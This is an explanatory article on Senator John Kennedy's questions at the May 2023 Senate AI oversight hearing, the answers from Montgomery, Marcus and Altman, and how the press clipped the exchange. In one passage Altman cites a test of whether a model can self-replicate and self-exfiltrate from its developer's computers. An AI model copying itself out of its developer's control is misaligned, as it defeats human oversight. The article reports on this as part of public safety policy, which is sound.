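# Senator John Kennedy's 2023 remark that "many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence"

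## Congress and AI before Kennedy spoke

On May 16, 2023, at a US Senate hearing on artificial intelligence, Senator John Kennedy asked three witnesses to assume, among other things, that many members of Congress do not understand the technology, and then to tell him what rules they would write for it. Kennedy, a Republican who had represented Louisiana in the Senate since 2017, is not related to the presidential family. Several of the seven senators who spoke before him that morning had already said that Congress was badly placed to regulate AI, and people inside and outside Congress had been saying similar things for years.

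### The hearing and its witnesses

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its ranking Republican. Blumenthal's office says the subcommittee covers legal issues involving technology and social media platforms, including online privacy and the effects of new technologies. Thirteen senators took part, nine Democrats and four Republicans, according to the law firm Akin Gump's same-day summary of the hearing (2023).

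Senators use a hearing of this kind to gather information, and they do not vote on bills at it. Witnesses submit written statements, summarize them aloud, and then take questions from each senator in turn. The Judiciary Committee customarily swears them in before they speak. The committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record printed by the US Government Publishing Office, shows that Blumenthal gave each senator seven minutes. A senator who wanted an answer from all three witnesses therefore had a little over two minutes for each, including the questions, which partly explains why senators interrupted so often.

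Senators can follow up on their seven minutes of questioning with questions for the record, which they send to witnesses in writing after a hearing. The witnesses answer in writing, and the committee prints the questions and answers with the transcript. Blumenthal kept the record open for a week. Four senators sent questions: Blumenthal, Kennedy, Dick Durbin of Illinois and Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

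The best-known witness was Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chaired its AI ethics board. She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was known as a critic of the methods behind current systems. He had recently signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

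### Why the subcommittee met in May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Two months later it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to New York Times figures cited by LexisNexis. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in early May the White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies. Hawley said at the hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

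Blumenthal announced the hearing on May 10. Axios' *OpenAI's Altman to testify at Senate hearing next week* (2023) quoted him as saying that AI "urgently needs rules and safeguards" and noted that this would be Altman's first public appearance on Capitol Hill. On the day of the hearing, Blumenthal described it as the first of a series meant to "write the rules of AI", with the aim of demystifying the new technologies and holding them accountable. Hawley more tentatively called it "a critical first step towards understanding what Congress should do", according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (2023). O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. He also noted that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before testifying, so some of the senators had already met him.

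Blumenthal opened with a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and had "failed to meet the moment". Senators returned to that comparison all morning.

The comparison with social media centered on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the thinking at the time was to stay out of a new industry's way and see what happened. He was unhappy with the results, which he said included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Senators of both parties concluded that Congress should act early this time. Altman accepted that Section 230 was the wrong framework for AI,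 but he resisted the wider analogy. When Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked him about false election information, he told her that "this is not social media." He said a person uses ChatGPT alone, as a tool for producing text that still needs some other channel to spread.

### Doubts about what Congress knew

Congress had also gained a reputation for not understanding technology during the social media years. In 2018, committees questioned technology executives, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, in televised hearings. Kornberg and Kinsella (2023) write that those hearings exposed lawmakers' ignorance of the technology, in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, also doubted his colleagues' technical expertise. A paper published in September 2018 by R Street (2018), a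 Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "Most of us are Gilligan," a reference to the hapless sailor in a 1960s television comedy about castaways. Johnson added that Congress did not have many professors, referring to another of the castaways.

The most informed witness to what members knew about AI was Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence from UCLA and founded a video game company, according to a later ABC17 News profile of lawmakers working on AI. In early March 2023, the New York Times article *As A.I. Booms, Lawmakers Struggle to Understand the Technology* (Kang and Satariano, 2023) reported that a few members were sounding alarms about AI but few were acting on it. Obernolte told the reporters that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main danger would not come from evil robots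 with lasers for eyes. Two weeks later, in an ABC News article that his office reprinted as *Lawmakers research AI to help better legislate tech* (Representative Jay Obernolte, 2023), he warned that Congress could not "regulate without understanding what we're doing", because it would then stifle something that could be very beneficial. Kennedy, also a Republican, would raise a similar worry in May.

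Obernolte's evidence was anecdotal, though good of its kind, because it came from conversations with colleagues. He was also arguing for a cautious approach to regulation, and confusion among his colleagues would support that position. (He later told ABC17 News that he was pleasantly impressed by how seriously members took the job of understanding AI.) But lawmakers who wanted to move faster admitted to much the same confusion. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic chair of the Intelligence Committee, said in The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence*, published that May, that "we're all trying to get educated as quickly as we can". Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told the magazine that Congress was behind the curve. Beyer himself was an exception, as he was studying for a master's degree in machine learning.

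### The advice Congress had lost

Members of Congress rely on their staff and on congressional agencies for technical advice. This support is better documented than members' own understanding of AI, with records of dates and budgets.

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give it early warning of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history last updated in 2020. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. It was limited by law to 143 employees and supplemented them with contractors. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during a drive to shrink government. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by appropriating money. The House tried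 to do this in 2019 with $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out.

Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised the office's professionals but argued that other agencies did the same work. Other critics called the office slow or biased towards liberal positions. Those who closed it did not say that Congress could do without technical advice. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii defended the office by asking the Senate how many senators could "fully grasp and synthesize highly scientific information", a version of Kennedy's first hypothesis 28 years before Kennedy stated it.

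The complaint about slowness carries some weight for AI. The Congressional Research Service cites participants in a 2018 Georgetown workshop who said the office's reports could take 18 months or more. ChatGPT was less than six months old when the subcommittee met. If the office had survived, it would hardly have had time to finish a full study of ChatGPT. But it also gave briefings and wrote short memoranda, and it would presumably have been following the underlying research for years.

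Congress had rebuilt part of what it gave up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team. The team started with 49 staff, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, so it was growing fast when Kennedy spoke. But a statement in the record of a House Science Committee hearing during the 2019–2020 Congress described GAO as "still far from filling the gap".

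Broader staff numbers point in both directions, and people who say that Congress has been hollowed out tend to quote only some of them.

| Body | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, budget | $21.3 million (fiscal 1995) | none since early 1996 | closed |
| GAO, all staff | 4,905 (1975) | 2,989 (2015) | down 39% |
| GAO, science and technology team | 49 (2019) | 175 (projected for 2025) | more than tripled |
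| Senate, all staff | 4,916 (1987) | 6,019 (2022) | up 22% |

The GAO totals, which come from Brookings' *Vital Stats*, are a weak measure of technical advice because most of GAO's work is auditing and because the number had recovered to 3,250 by fiscal year 2019, according to a fact sheet from the Foundation for American Innovation. The Senate's staff grew over a similar period, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (2023) attributes the growth partly to leadership offices, where one would not expect to find people who understand machine learning.

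In a 2016 survey that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", but 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. The question covered all policy, not only technology. Kornberg and Kinsella also describe a case where insufficient advice may have cost money. In 2009 Congress passed a law to digitize medical records without addressing how hospitals would transfer them to one another, which slowed a program that cost the government $30 billion.

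Kennedy's hypothesis is easy to believe because members who had not studied AI themselves had fewer sources of advice than members in 1994. But this evidence does not show what any particular senator knew about AI in May 2023.

### What senators said before Kennedy's turn

In his opening statement, Durbin said it was humbling to look at how Congress had dealt with innovation and rapid change, because "we're not designed for that". He saw the Senate's purpose as slowing things down and taking a harder look. This criticism concerns the institution's speed and would apply even if every senator understood AI. When his turn to question came, Durbin also raised doubts about knowledge, saying he was not sure that Congress could respond "quickly and with enough expertise". He asked Marcus which existing agency could take on the job. Marcus said that several could do parts of it, but that a new Cabinet-level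 organization was needed because of the number of risks and the amount of information to keep up with.

Hawley told the witnesses that his questions were an attempt "to get my head around" what large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, could do. He did not criticize Congress at this stage.

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full committee, turned the doubts into a proposal modeled on nuclear power. Nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, he said, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it first. Under AI licensing, a company would need a government permit to build or release certain systems, and the government could withdraw the permit. In his opening statement, Altman had suggested something similar for models above a certain capability threshold. Graham asked whether the simplest and most effective way to do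 it would be an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and said such an agency should be easy to create.

Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about a new agency, and Marcus said "Absolutely." Montgomery disagreed and wanted to build on existing regulators. When Graham pressed her on whether there should be a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so," though she allowed that some AI tools might need a licence. Her position followed from what IBM called precision regulation, under which the law should set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than regulate the technology itself. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could think such a transformative technology needed no agency. He then asked Altman whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, and Altman said that it clearly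 should.

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, spoke next. He said Congress had "demonstrably failed" to pass meaningful regulation of social media and had struggled even with a bill to open up the platforms' algorithms, a first step towards understanding them. He thought Congress must not be as late with generative AI. Montgomery returned to the agency question, arguing that existing regulators had said they could act within their own fields and that Congress should not slow the response to risks that were already real. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed on both points. Coons ran slightly over his time asking Marcus about international bodies, and Blumenthal then called on Kennedy.

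## What Kennedy asked and what the witnesses answered

Kennedy gave the witnesses three statements, which he called hypotheses, and asked them to assume "for the moment" that they were true. He then asked what rules they would write. He spent much of his turn trying to get concrete answers from witnesses who had come with prepared positions.

### The three hypotheses

Kennedy's first hypothesis was "Many Members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record. The second was that this might not stop Congress from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and regulating the technology in a way that could hurt it. The third was that the AI community likely has a "berserk wing" that could "intentionally or unintentionally" use AI to kill everyone and "hurt us the entire time that we are dying".

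Kennedy told the witnesses to assume all of this, then asked each to name, in plain English, "two or three reforms, regulations, if any" that they would put in place as "queen or king for a day".

Kennedy said "many" members, not "most" or "all", so a few well-informed members like Obernolte would not refute his hypothesis. Congress has 535 voting members, and many of them could fail to understand AI while many others understood it well. Kennedy did not say which group he belonged to. He also hedged his other claims, saying that ignorance "may not" hold Congress back and that its rules "could" do harm. His strongest word was "likely", which he applied to the existence of the berserk wing, not to the killing.

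Kennedy's hypotheses support conflicting conclusions. If Congress is both ignorant and eager, it should legislate narrowly or not at all, but if some AI developers might kill everyone, it can hardly do nothing. Kennedy was in effect asking for a rule that would prevent a catastrophe and that people who do not understand AI could write without damaging it. The question is hard, and better than its comic phrasing suggests. He also demanded plain English, since members who do not understand the technology cannot judge an answer full of jargon. By making the witnesses monarchs for a day, he let them ignore what could pass the Senate. The words "if any" also allowed them to propose nothing, though none of them did.

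Kennedy worried about haste, while Durbin and Coons, who had spoken before him, had mostly feared that Congress would act too slowly.

### Did Kennedy assert them?

Kennedy used the words "hypothesis" and "assume" three times each, and he never said that any of the statements was true. Taken literally, his remarks contained no claim about what members of Congress understood. People can ask others to assume something without believing it themselves, as lawyers do when they ask expert witnesses to take certain facts as given and say what would follow.

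But someone who wants practical advice seldom chooses assumptions he thinks are false, because the advice would be useless to him. Kennedy wanted practical advice, and he told the witnesses that this was their chance "to tell us how to get this right". Several colleagues had already criticized Congress that morning, so the first hypothesis would have surprised nobody in the room. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version that the website Tech Policy Press published the same day, also marks a laugh just after "plunging in with enthusiasm". Listeners could fairly conclude that Kennedy thought the first two hypotheses were more or less true and was joking about Congress.

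Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume both the remark about Congress and the one about a berserk wing, so anyone who treats the first as his own claim should treat the second the same way. Some people did take the berserk wing as a claim. In *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Diziet (2023) wrote that Kennedy had "explicitly called out" an existential threat, and hoped for more questions like his. Another LessWrong post, *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, included the request to assume but quoted only the hypothesis about the berserk wing, omitting the one about Congress.

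A month later Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the claim outright. "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area," he told a Politico technology event on June 15, according to Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing‘ in AI regulation* (2023). It is reasonable to infer that Kennedy believed many members do not understand AI, but a report that he "said" so leaves out the words that made it an assumption.

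None of the witnesses challenged the hypotheses, and only Altman referred back to one of them.

### Montgomery: rules for risky uses

Montgomery answered first and began with "transparency and explainability". Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency. She said companies should disclose the data they use to train AI, the model and how it performs, and that there should be "continuous governance" of these models. Kennedy asked who would do the governing. She listed technology governance, organizational governance and rules, and he asked which rules.

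Montgomery then said the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal, would outlaw some uses of AI as too dangerous. Kennedy restated this in plainer terms, asking whether she meant that Congress should first pass a law allowing AI for some uses and not others. She did not directly say yes, but answered, "We need to define the highest-risk uses of AI." When he asked if there was anything else, she added impact assessments, in which companies test how a system could affect the public, and protection for training data. She also wanted companies to "show their work".

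Kennedy asked her six questions during this answer. She described much the same policy she had set out in her opening statement, but she never named a use that Congress should ban or restrict. A few minutes earlier, she had told Coons that any algorithm used in elections should come with disclosures about its data and performance. Repeating that to Kennedy would have given him at least one specific rule.

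Her approach does suit a Congress that might legislate clumsily, because a bad rule about hiring software would harm only hiring software. It offers much less protection against a berserk wing, whose members would presumably ignore requirements such as impact assessments. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat who questioned the witnesses straight after Kennedy, objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She said she did not know how a regulator who set rules by use would tell the two apart.

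Montgomery came closest to addressing the first hypothesis later in the hearing, in an exchange with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. She said she would encourage Congress "to make sure it understands the technology" and has the skills and resources to regulate its uses. She also said she could "absolutely" imagine a need for something like a nimble monitoring agency, a much more favorable answer than she had given Graham.

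### Marcus: review before release

Kennedy had lost some patience by the time he reached Marcus. "This is your shot, man," he said, and asked for specifics instead of concepts.

Marcus's numbered list began with a safety review before widespread release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new medicines. "Somebody has to have their eyeballs on it," he said, before a product reaches 100 million people. Kennedy called the proposal a good one but said he was not sure he agreed with it, and Marcus replied that Kennedy had not asked for three proposals he would agree with.

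Next Marcus wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that would track AI systems before and after release, with the power to recall them. Finally he wanted funding for research on short-term and long-term AI safety. He gave the example of an "AI constitution", an idea Coons had described just before Kennedy's turn, in which developers give a model principles to guide its decisions instead of training it on every kind of harmful content. Marcus thought current technology was poor at behaving ethically and honestly, and he objected that money was going into making models bigger rather than more trustworthy. Kennedy then cut him off to leave time for Altman.

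Of the three answers, this one best met Kennedy's demand for plain English. Most Americans know roughly what the FDA does and what a recall is, and a legislator could write the 100 million figure into a bill. The research proposal was vaguer because it didn't specify how much money to spend or who would spend it.

Marcus also left out what a system would have to show to pass the review. He was slightly more specific with Hirono, telling her that a company would make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits of its product outweighed the harms, and that scientifically qualified outsiders would check it. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He said an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released a product like that. He added more than once that he was not an expert on designing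 agencies.

Given Kennedy's assumptions, the weakness of Marcus's plan is its threshold of 100 million people. A review that starts when a product is about to reach that many people would catch a careless company with a popular chatbot, but not a small group using a dangerous model in private, and Kennedy's "berserk wing" might well be a small group. Marcus's monitoring agency could help, but only if it watched more than products on the market.

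### Altman: licences, tests and audits

Kennedy let Altman speak without interruption. Altman also numbered his proposals, and they fit together as parts of one system.

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", make sure that licence holders met safety standards, and take licences away.
2. The standards would center on dangerous capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something seriously harmful. A model would have to pass specific tests before release.
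3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Altman said the tests addressed "what you said in your third hypothesis", meaning the berserk wing. He gave the example of a test OpenAI had used to check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and get out of the computers its developer controls. He offered to send Kennedy's office a long list of other capabilities worth testing for.

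Altman's answer was the most complete of the three, because he said who would decide, what they would check and what would happen to a company that failed. But it was less specific than it sounds. He did not define the "certain scale", and he described the passing grade as "percentages of performance on question X or Y" without specifying the questions or the percentages. Kennedy had asked for plain English, so he could also reasonably have asked Altman to explain "self-exfiltrate".

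When other senators pressed him, Altman gave some of the detail Kennedy had wanted. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him to define what a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant, and Altman at first wanted to follow up with the senator's office. When Ossoff insisted, he named two: persuading or manipulating people, and helping to create novel biological agents.

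Altman also told Hirono that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems that might come later, "not for what these models are capable of today". He had not made this distinction to Kennedy, so anyone who heard only that exchange could easily have thought he was asking the government to license ChatGPT.

Altman's plan has a clear advantage over the others in dealing with the berserk wing, because it would apply to a powerful model before anyone used it, however few people had access. But a licensing agency can only refuse people who apply, so it would need a way to find those who don't. Altman had told Durbin that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive chips gave the United States leverage over AI companies. He was talking about international standards, but the same scarcity might also help a domestic regulator.

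Kennedy's second hypothesis, that Congress might damage the technology, is harder to reconcile with creating a new agency. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later asked about the dangers of having one. Altman said an agency could slow American industry while China moved ahead, and could leave small companies and open-source projects with burdens only a firm like OpenAI could handle. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. He thought the rules might keep out small competitors without really changing anything else.

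### "I love my current job"

Kennedy asked Altman to send him the list of tests, and Altman said, "We will do that." Kennedy then asked, "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?" This question is the best-known part of the exchange.

"I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to "administer those rules", and Altman answered as though Kennedy had asked whether he wanted to. This was a natural reading, because people who ask whether someone is qualified for a post often have an offer in mind, and Altman had just proposed an agency that would need a head. Kasperowicz (2023), in the Fox News report *OpenAI CEO Altman politely declines job as top AI regulator*, took the reply as a refusal. But Kennedy did not offer Altman a post or explicitly ask him to lead an agency, and "administer those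 rules" could also describe work lower down in an agency. He could not have made a real offer, because the agency did not exist and presidents, not individual senators, nominate the heads of federal agencies.

Altman never said whether he would be qualified, and Kennedy did not ask again. Altman ran a company that had tested its own models for dangerous capabilities, and few people in government had similar experience. But he would have been regulating OpenAI and its competitors, so the answer depends on whether "qualified" means knowledgeable enough or impartial enough. In May 2023, the people who knew the most about AI were often not impartial enough to regulate it.

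Kennedy then asked whether there were "people out there that would be qualified". Altman answered yes and offered to supply names, which Kennedy had not requested: "We'd be happy to send you recommendations for people out there, yes."

Sources differ on who made that offer. Hendrix's rush transcript runs it into Kennedy's own speech, so that the senator seems to promise recommendations to Altman, and has Kennedy say "Cool" after the remark about the job. The official record attributes the offer to Altman and has no "Cool". *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, which a viewer compiled while watching, also attributes the offer to Altman, and it makes sense only coming from him. The rush transcript carried a note that quotations should be checked against the video. It also omits two of Kennedy's short questions to Montgomery, "Governance by whom?" and "Such as?", which makes that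 exchange look gentler than it was.

OpenAI was offering to recommend people to regulate OpenAI. Yet if many members of Congress do not understand AI, they need advice from people who do, and a large share of those people worked for the companies. One commenter on the LessWrong post defended relying on industry experts, arguing that the more competent parts of government bring them in for a year or so and largely defer to them. But the commenter regretted that the recommendations would come from OpenAI, which they said had been the first to speed up the race, when groups that had committed not to accelerate AI might have made them instead.

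Later, Senator Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Senator Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. If both were right, an agency without industry experts would fail, but one close to industry would usually fail too. Kennedy's question about who was qualified raised this difficulty, but he did not pursue it.

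Kennedy instead asked Altman, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman said no. "I'm paid enough for health insurance," he said. "I have no equity in OpenAI." Equity is a share in a company's ownership, and founders of successful technology companies usually get most of their wealth from it. Kennedy said "Really?" and Altman confirmed it. Altman had told the senators in his opening statement that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, which made his lack of equity a little less unusual than it would have been at another company.

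Because Altman was under oath, the exact scope of his answer matters. He spoke about his pay and his equity in OpenAI, but not about his other income or investments, which Kennedy did not ask about. His answer bears on whether he stood to gain personally from OpenAI's success, and so from the rules he had just recommended, but it does not show that he had modest means. Anyone who took the answer at face value would have trusted those recommendations somewhat more.

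Kennedy found this interesting and told Altman, "You need a lawyer or an agent," apparently meaning someone to negotiate better pay. Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

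## How the remarks were clipped and reported

Much of the first coverage hardly mentioned Kennedy. Reporters led with Altman's request for regulation, as in Axios' *OpenAI CEO in "historic" move calls for regulation before Congress* (2023), and those who quoted Kennedy usually kept one remark. Quoting a remark alone could change its meaning, because Kennedy had arranged his remarks in a sequence, moving from the hypotheses to the rules, then to who could run them, and finally to Altman's money.

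### The hypotheses

News reporters mostly dropped Kennedy's hypotheses and kept the request that followed them. *At the Senate’s first AI hearing* (WorkLife, 2023), which first ran in the trade publication Digiday, quotes his request without them, asking what laws the witnesses would enact if "king or queen for a day". Kennedy said "queen or king", but the omission matters more than the misquotation because he had asked for rules on the assumption that a badly informed Congress would be writing them. WorkLife also summarized Altman's plan as an independent agency that could conduct audits and issue licences. In the official record on the Government Publishing Office's GovInfo site, Altman wanted the audits done by outside experts independent of both the agency and the company.

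Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) ran together two remarks that Kennedy had made to different witnesses. He told Montgomery that this was the witnesses' chance to help Congress get it right, and later asked Marcus "what, if any, rules we ought to implement". Axios printed the second remark as "tell us what rules to implement." Omitting "if any" removes the possibility that Congress should pass no rules, and makes Kennedy sound keener to regulate than he was. The shortened quotation fitted the article, which was about AI leaders "practically begging" for regulation.

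SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT's Chief Testifies Before Congress, Calls for New Agency*, a wire report, left Kennedy out. It kept Altman's proposal to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" and described this as a hint at futuristic concerns. Readers would think Altman had brought up runaway AI himself, when he was answering Kennedy's third hypothesis, that AI could be used to kill people. The difference is relevant to a complaint critics made that week. In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, a WNYC public radio segment, host Brooke Gladstone called the hearing "one of the best AI marketing campaigns ever", and her guest argued that talk of world-destroying technology cast Altman as a hero. Altman did talk that way elsewhere in the hearing, but in this exchange Kennedy raised the danger first and asked what to do about it.

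People who worried about an AI catastrophe kept what the reporters had dropped. The collection of quotations on LessWrong included only one of Kennedy's hypotheses, the one about the berserk wing. It also appeared on a second forum, where the selection misled at least one reader. This commenter was surprised at how directly the hearing had dealt with core AI safety issues, and the compiler replied that the quoted parts were much more focused on those issues than the rest.

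HYGO News, a site that posts clips of political hearings, published a page titled *3 Hypotheses From Kennedy*, and the title continues, "Congress Doesn't Understand AI, Could Hurt AI, Could Hurt Us". This changes Kennedy's "many Members" to Congress as a whole and presents his assumptions as statements. The last phrase makes Congress the threat to the public, whereas Kennedy's third hypothesis concerned a wing of the AI community. HYGO News also wrongly described Kennedy as opening the hearing.

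This page looks machine-written. It repeats a few stock sentences under about twenty headings, and its quotations come from an automatic transcript that HYGO labels unverified. It also includes the claim that the clip "moved on conservative media", with no outlet named and no figures.

HYGO also published the exchange as video. The page for the longer version, HYGO News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI Regulations & ChatGPT*, puts the conversation with Altman before the hypotheses, so Altman refers to "your third hypothesis" before Kennedy has stated any. A shorter video, HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, begins where Kennedy turns to Altman, so viewers hear the reference but not the hypotheses. HYGO gives no view counts for either video, so its pages don't show whether the clips reached a large audience.

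### The question about administering the rules

Reporters who did write about Kennedy were mostly interested in his question to Altman about administering the rules. Kasperowicz's headline for Fox News described Altman as politely declining a job. The page opens with the video Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) and later quotes Kennedy's question word for word, so anyone who read that far could see that he had made no offer. But the aggregator WebJosh ran a blurb, credited to Fox, saying that Altman "declined an offer to become the top federal regulator". The blurb left out Kennedy's question, so people who saw only the blurb could not check the claim against what he had asked.

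Other outlets paraphrased the question. Fung (2023) covered it for CNN in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*. TechYes carries a copy of The Verge's report, *Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI*. Gizmodo's *Congress gives Sam Altman a big kiss* returned to the question later, and TechCrunch mentioned Kennedy when introducing an interview with Marcus.

| Source | Wording | Change from the record |
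|---|---|---|
| Official record, first question | "Would you be qualified ... to administer those rules?" | |
| Fox News, photo caption | whether Altman "would want to administer" the rules | ability becomes willingness |
| Kasperowicz, aggregator's blurb | Altman "declined an offer" | a question becomes a job offer |
| TechYes (The Verge's text) | if he would be "interested in working at" an agency | ability becomes willingness |
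| Fung | whether he "might consider heading up" an agency | willingness, and the top post |
| On the Media | if he "might be the one to oversee" a regulatory body | the top post |
| Gizmodo | if he'd "be interested in running" an agency | willingness and the top post, with Congress asking instead of Kennedy |
| Official record, second question | "Are there people out there that would be qualified?" | |
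| TechCrunch | Kennedy asked him "to pick his own regulators" | Altman's offer becomes Kennedy's request |

Most of these writers reported a question about Altman's ability as one about his willingness. This error is forgivable, because they were in effect reporting the question Altman chose to answer. Describing the role as head of the agency is a more serious error, which The Verge avoided. Gladstone's paraphrase on the radio was as loose as the others, but she then played the recording, so her listeners could judge for themselves.

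The official record lacks the "Cool" that Kennedy says after Altman's joke in Hendrix's rush transcript. The word also appears in the program's transcript of that recording and in HYGO's automatic one, so Kennedy probably did say it, and whoever prepared the printed version probably edited it out. They may have edited Altman's words too. In HYGO's transcript he starts to say "I make no…" before he gets to health insurance, where the official record has only "No." The printed record is a better guide to who asked what than to how friendly the exchange sounded. Fung wrote that Kennedy "visibly brightened" when Altman set out his proposals and then began joking with him, which can't be checked from a transcript.

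### "Pick his own regulators"

TechCrunch's interviewer wrote that Altman had charmed Kennedy into asking him "to pick his own regulators". HYGO wrote in its caption for the longer video that Kennedy asked if Altman "could recommend some people" to oversee a new agency, "that is, to pick his own regulators". HYGO did not credit Slate, which had already published the same sentence. The transcript directly under the caption shows instead that Kennedy asked whether qualified people exist, and Altman volunteered to send recommendations.

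Slate's "asked for recommendations" is a defensible summary of what Kennedy wanted, though he never used those words. People who ask whether anyone is qualified for a job are often hoping for names. Altman seems to have taken the question that way, and Kennedy answered his offer with "Okay." "Pick" is a stronger claim, because a person who picks regulators decides who they will be, and Kennedy had only agreed to receive suggestions for posts at an agency that did not exist. Slate's sentence also mentioned the recommendations, so a reader could see how the writer got from them to "pick," while TechCrunch reported only the conclusion.

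Fung correctly wrote that Altman offered to send Kennedy's office some potential candidates, and Fox also credited Altman with the idea. TechCrunch and the collection of quotations on LessWrong both made cuts, but Kennedy comes across as much kinder in the LessWrong version. It omitted the question about Altman's own qualifications and the joke that followed, leaving Kennedy's question about whether there were qualified people and Altman's offer to find some.

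### The criticism and the replies

The short version caught on with critics because it expressed a real worry in a few words. Regulatory capture can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because officials who depend on an industry for their information, their colleagues and perhaps their next job can come to see its problems as the industry does. If a company also suggests the officials, much of that influence is in place before the agency opens. Gladstone compared Kennedy's question to "asking the fox to guard the henhouse". Her guest, Will Oremus of The Washington Post, wondered if it even counted as capture when "they just hand you the keys to the regulations".

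Oremus backed this up by arguing that Altman was inviting some kinds of regulation and resisting others. He said Altman had sidestepped Marcus's calls for companies to reveal their training data and had played down the use of copyrighted work. If Oremus is right, even honest people recommended by Altman might well share Altman's preferences about which rules to write. Oremus also said that Altman did not think AI companies should be liable when their models steer people wrong. That is harsher than what Altman told Senator Hawley. Altman said he thought people could already sue OpenAI and that clearer laws would "definitely" be a good thing.

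Other critics objected to Altman's access to Congress in general. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told Fung it was "very very bad" that the head of a company facing regulation could "present a magic show to the regulators". She was referring to a dinner the evening before the hearing, where Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to roughly 60 House members. During the hearing, Senators Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned private conversations with him. Oremus pointed out that members of Google's ethical AI team, who had written an early warning about large language models, were not invited to testify. Axios reported a similar complaint that Congress needed to consult far beyond the industry. It also reported that some people in the industry feared early rules would lock in the lead of companies such as OpenAI and Google.

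Hawley's warning that industries usually capture their regulators applied to any agency, whoever chose its staff, and was not a response to Kennedy. He called such capture the history of the past 100 years, though he allowed that an AI agency might be different. He proposed instead a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue, alone or in a class action. Marcus replied that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow for many of the harms. "Wait, you think it'd be slower than Congress?" Hawley asked. Marcus said that in some ways it would be, because a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation was a powerful tool, and Marcus said he did not want to rule it out.

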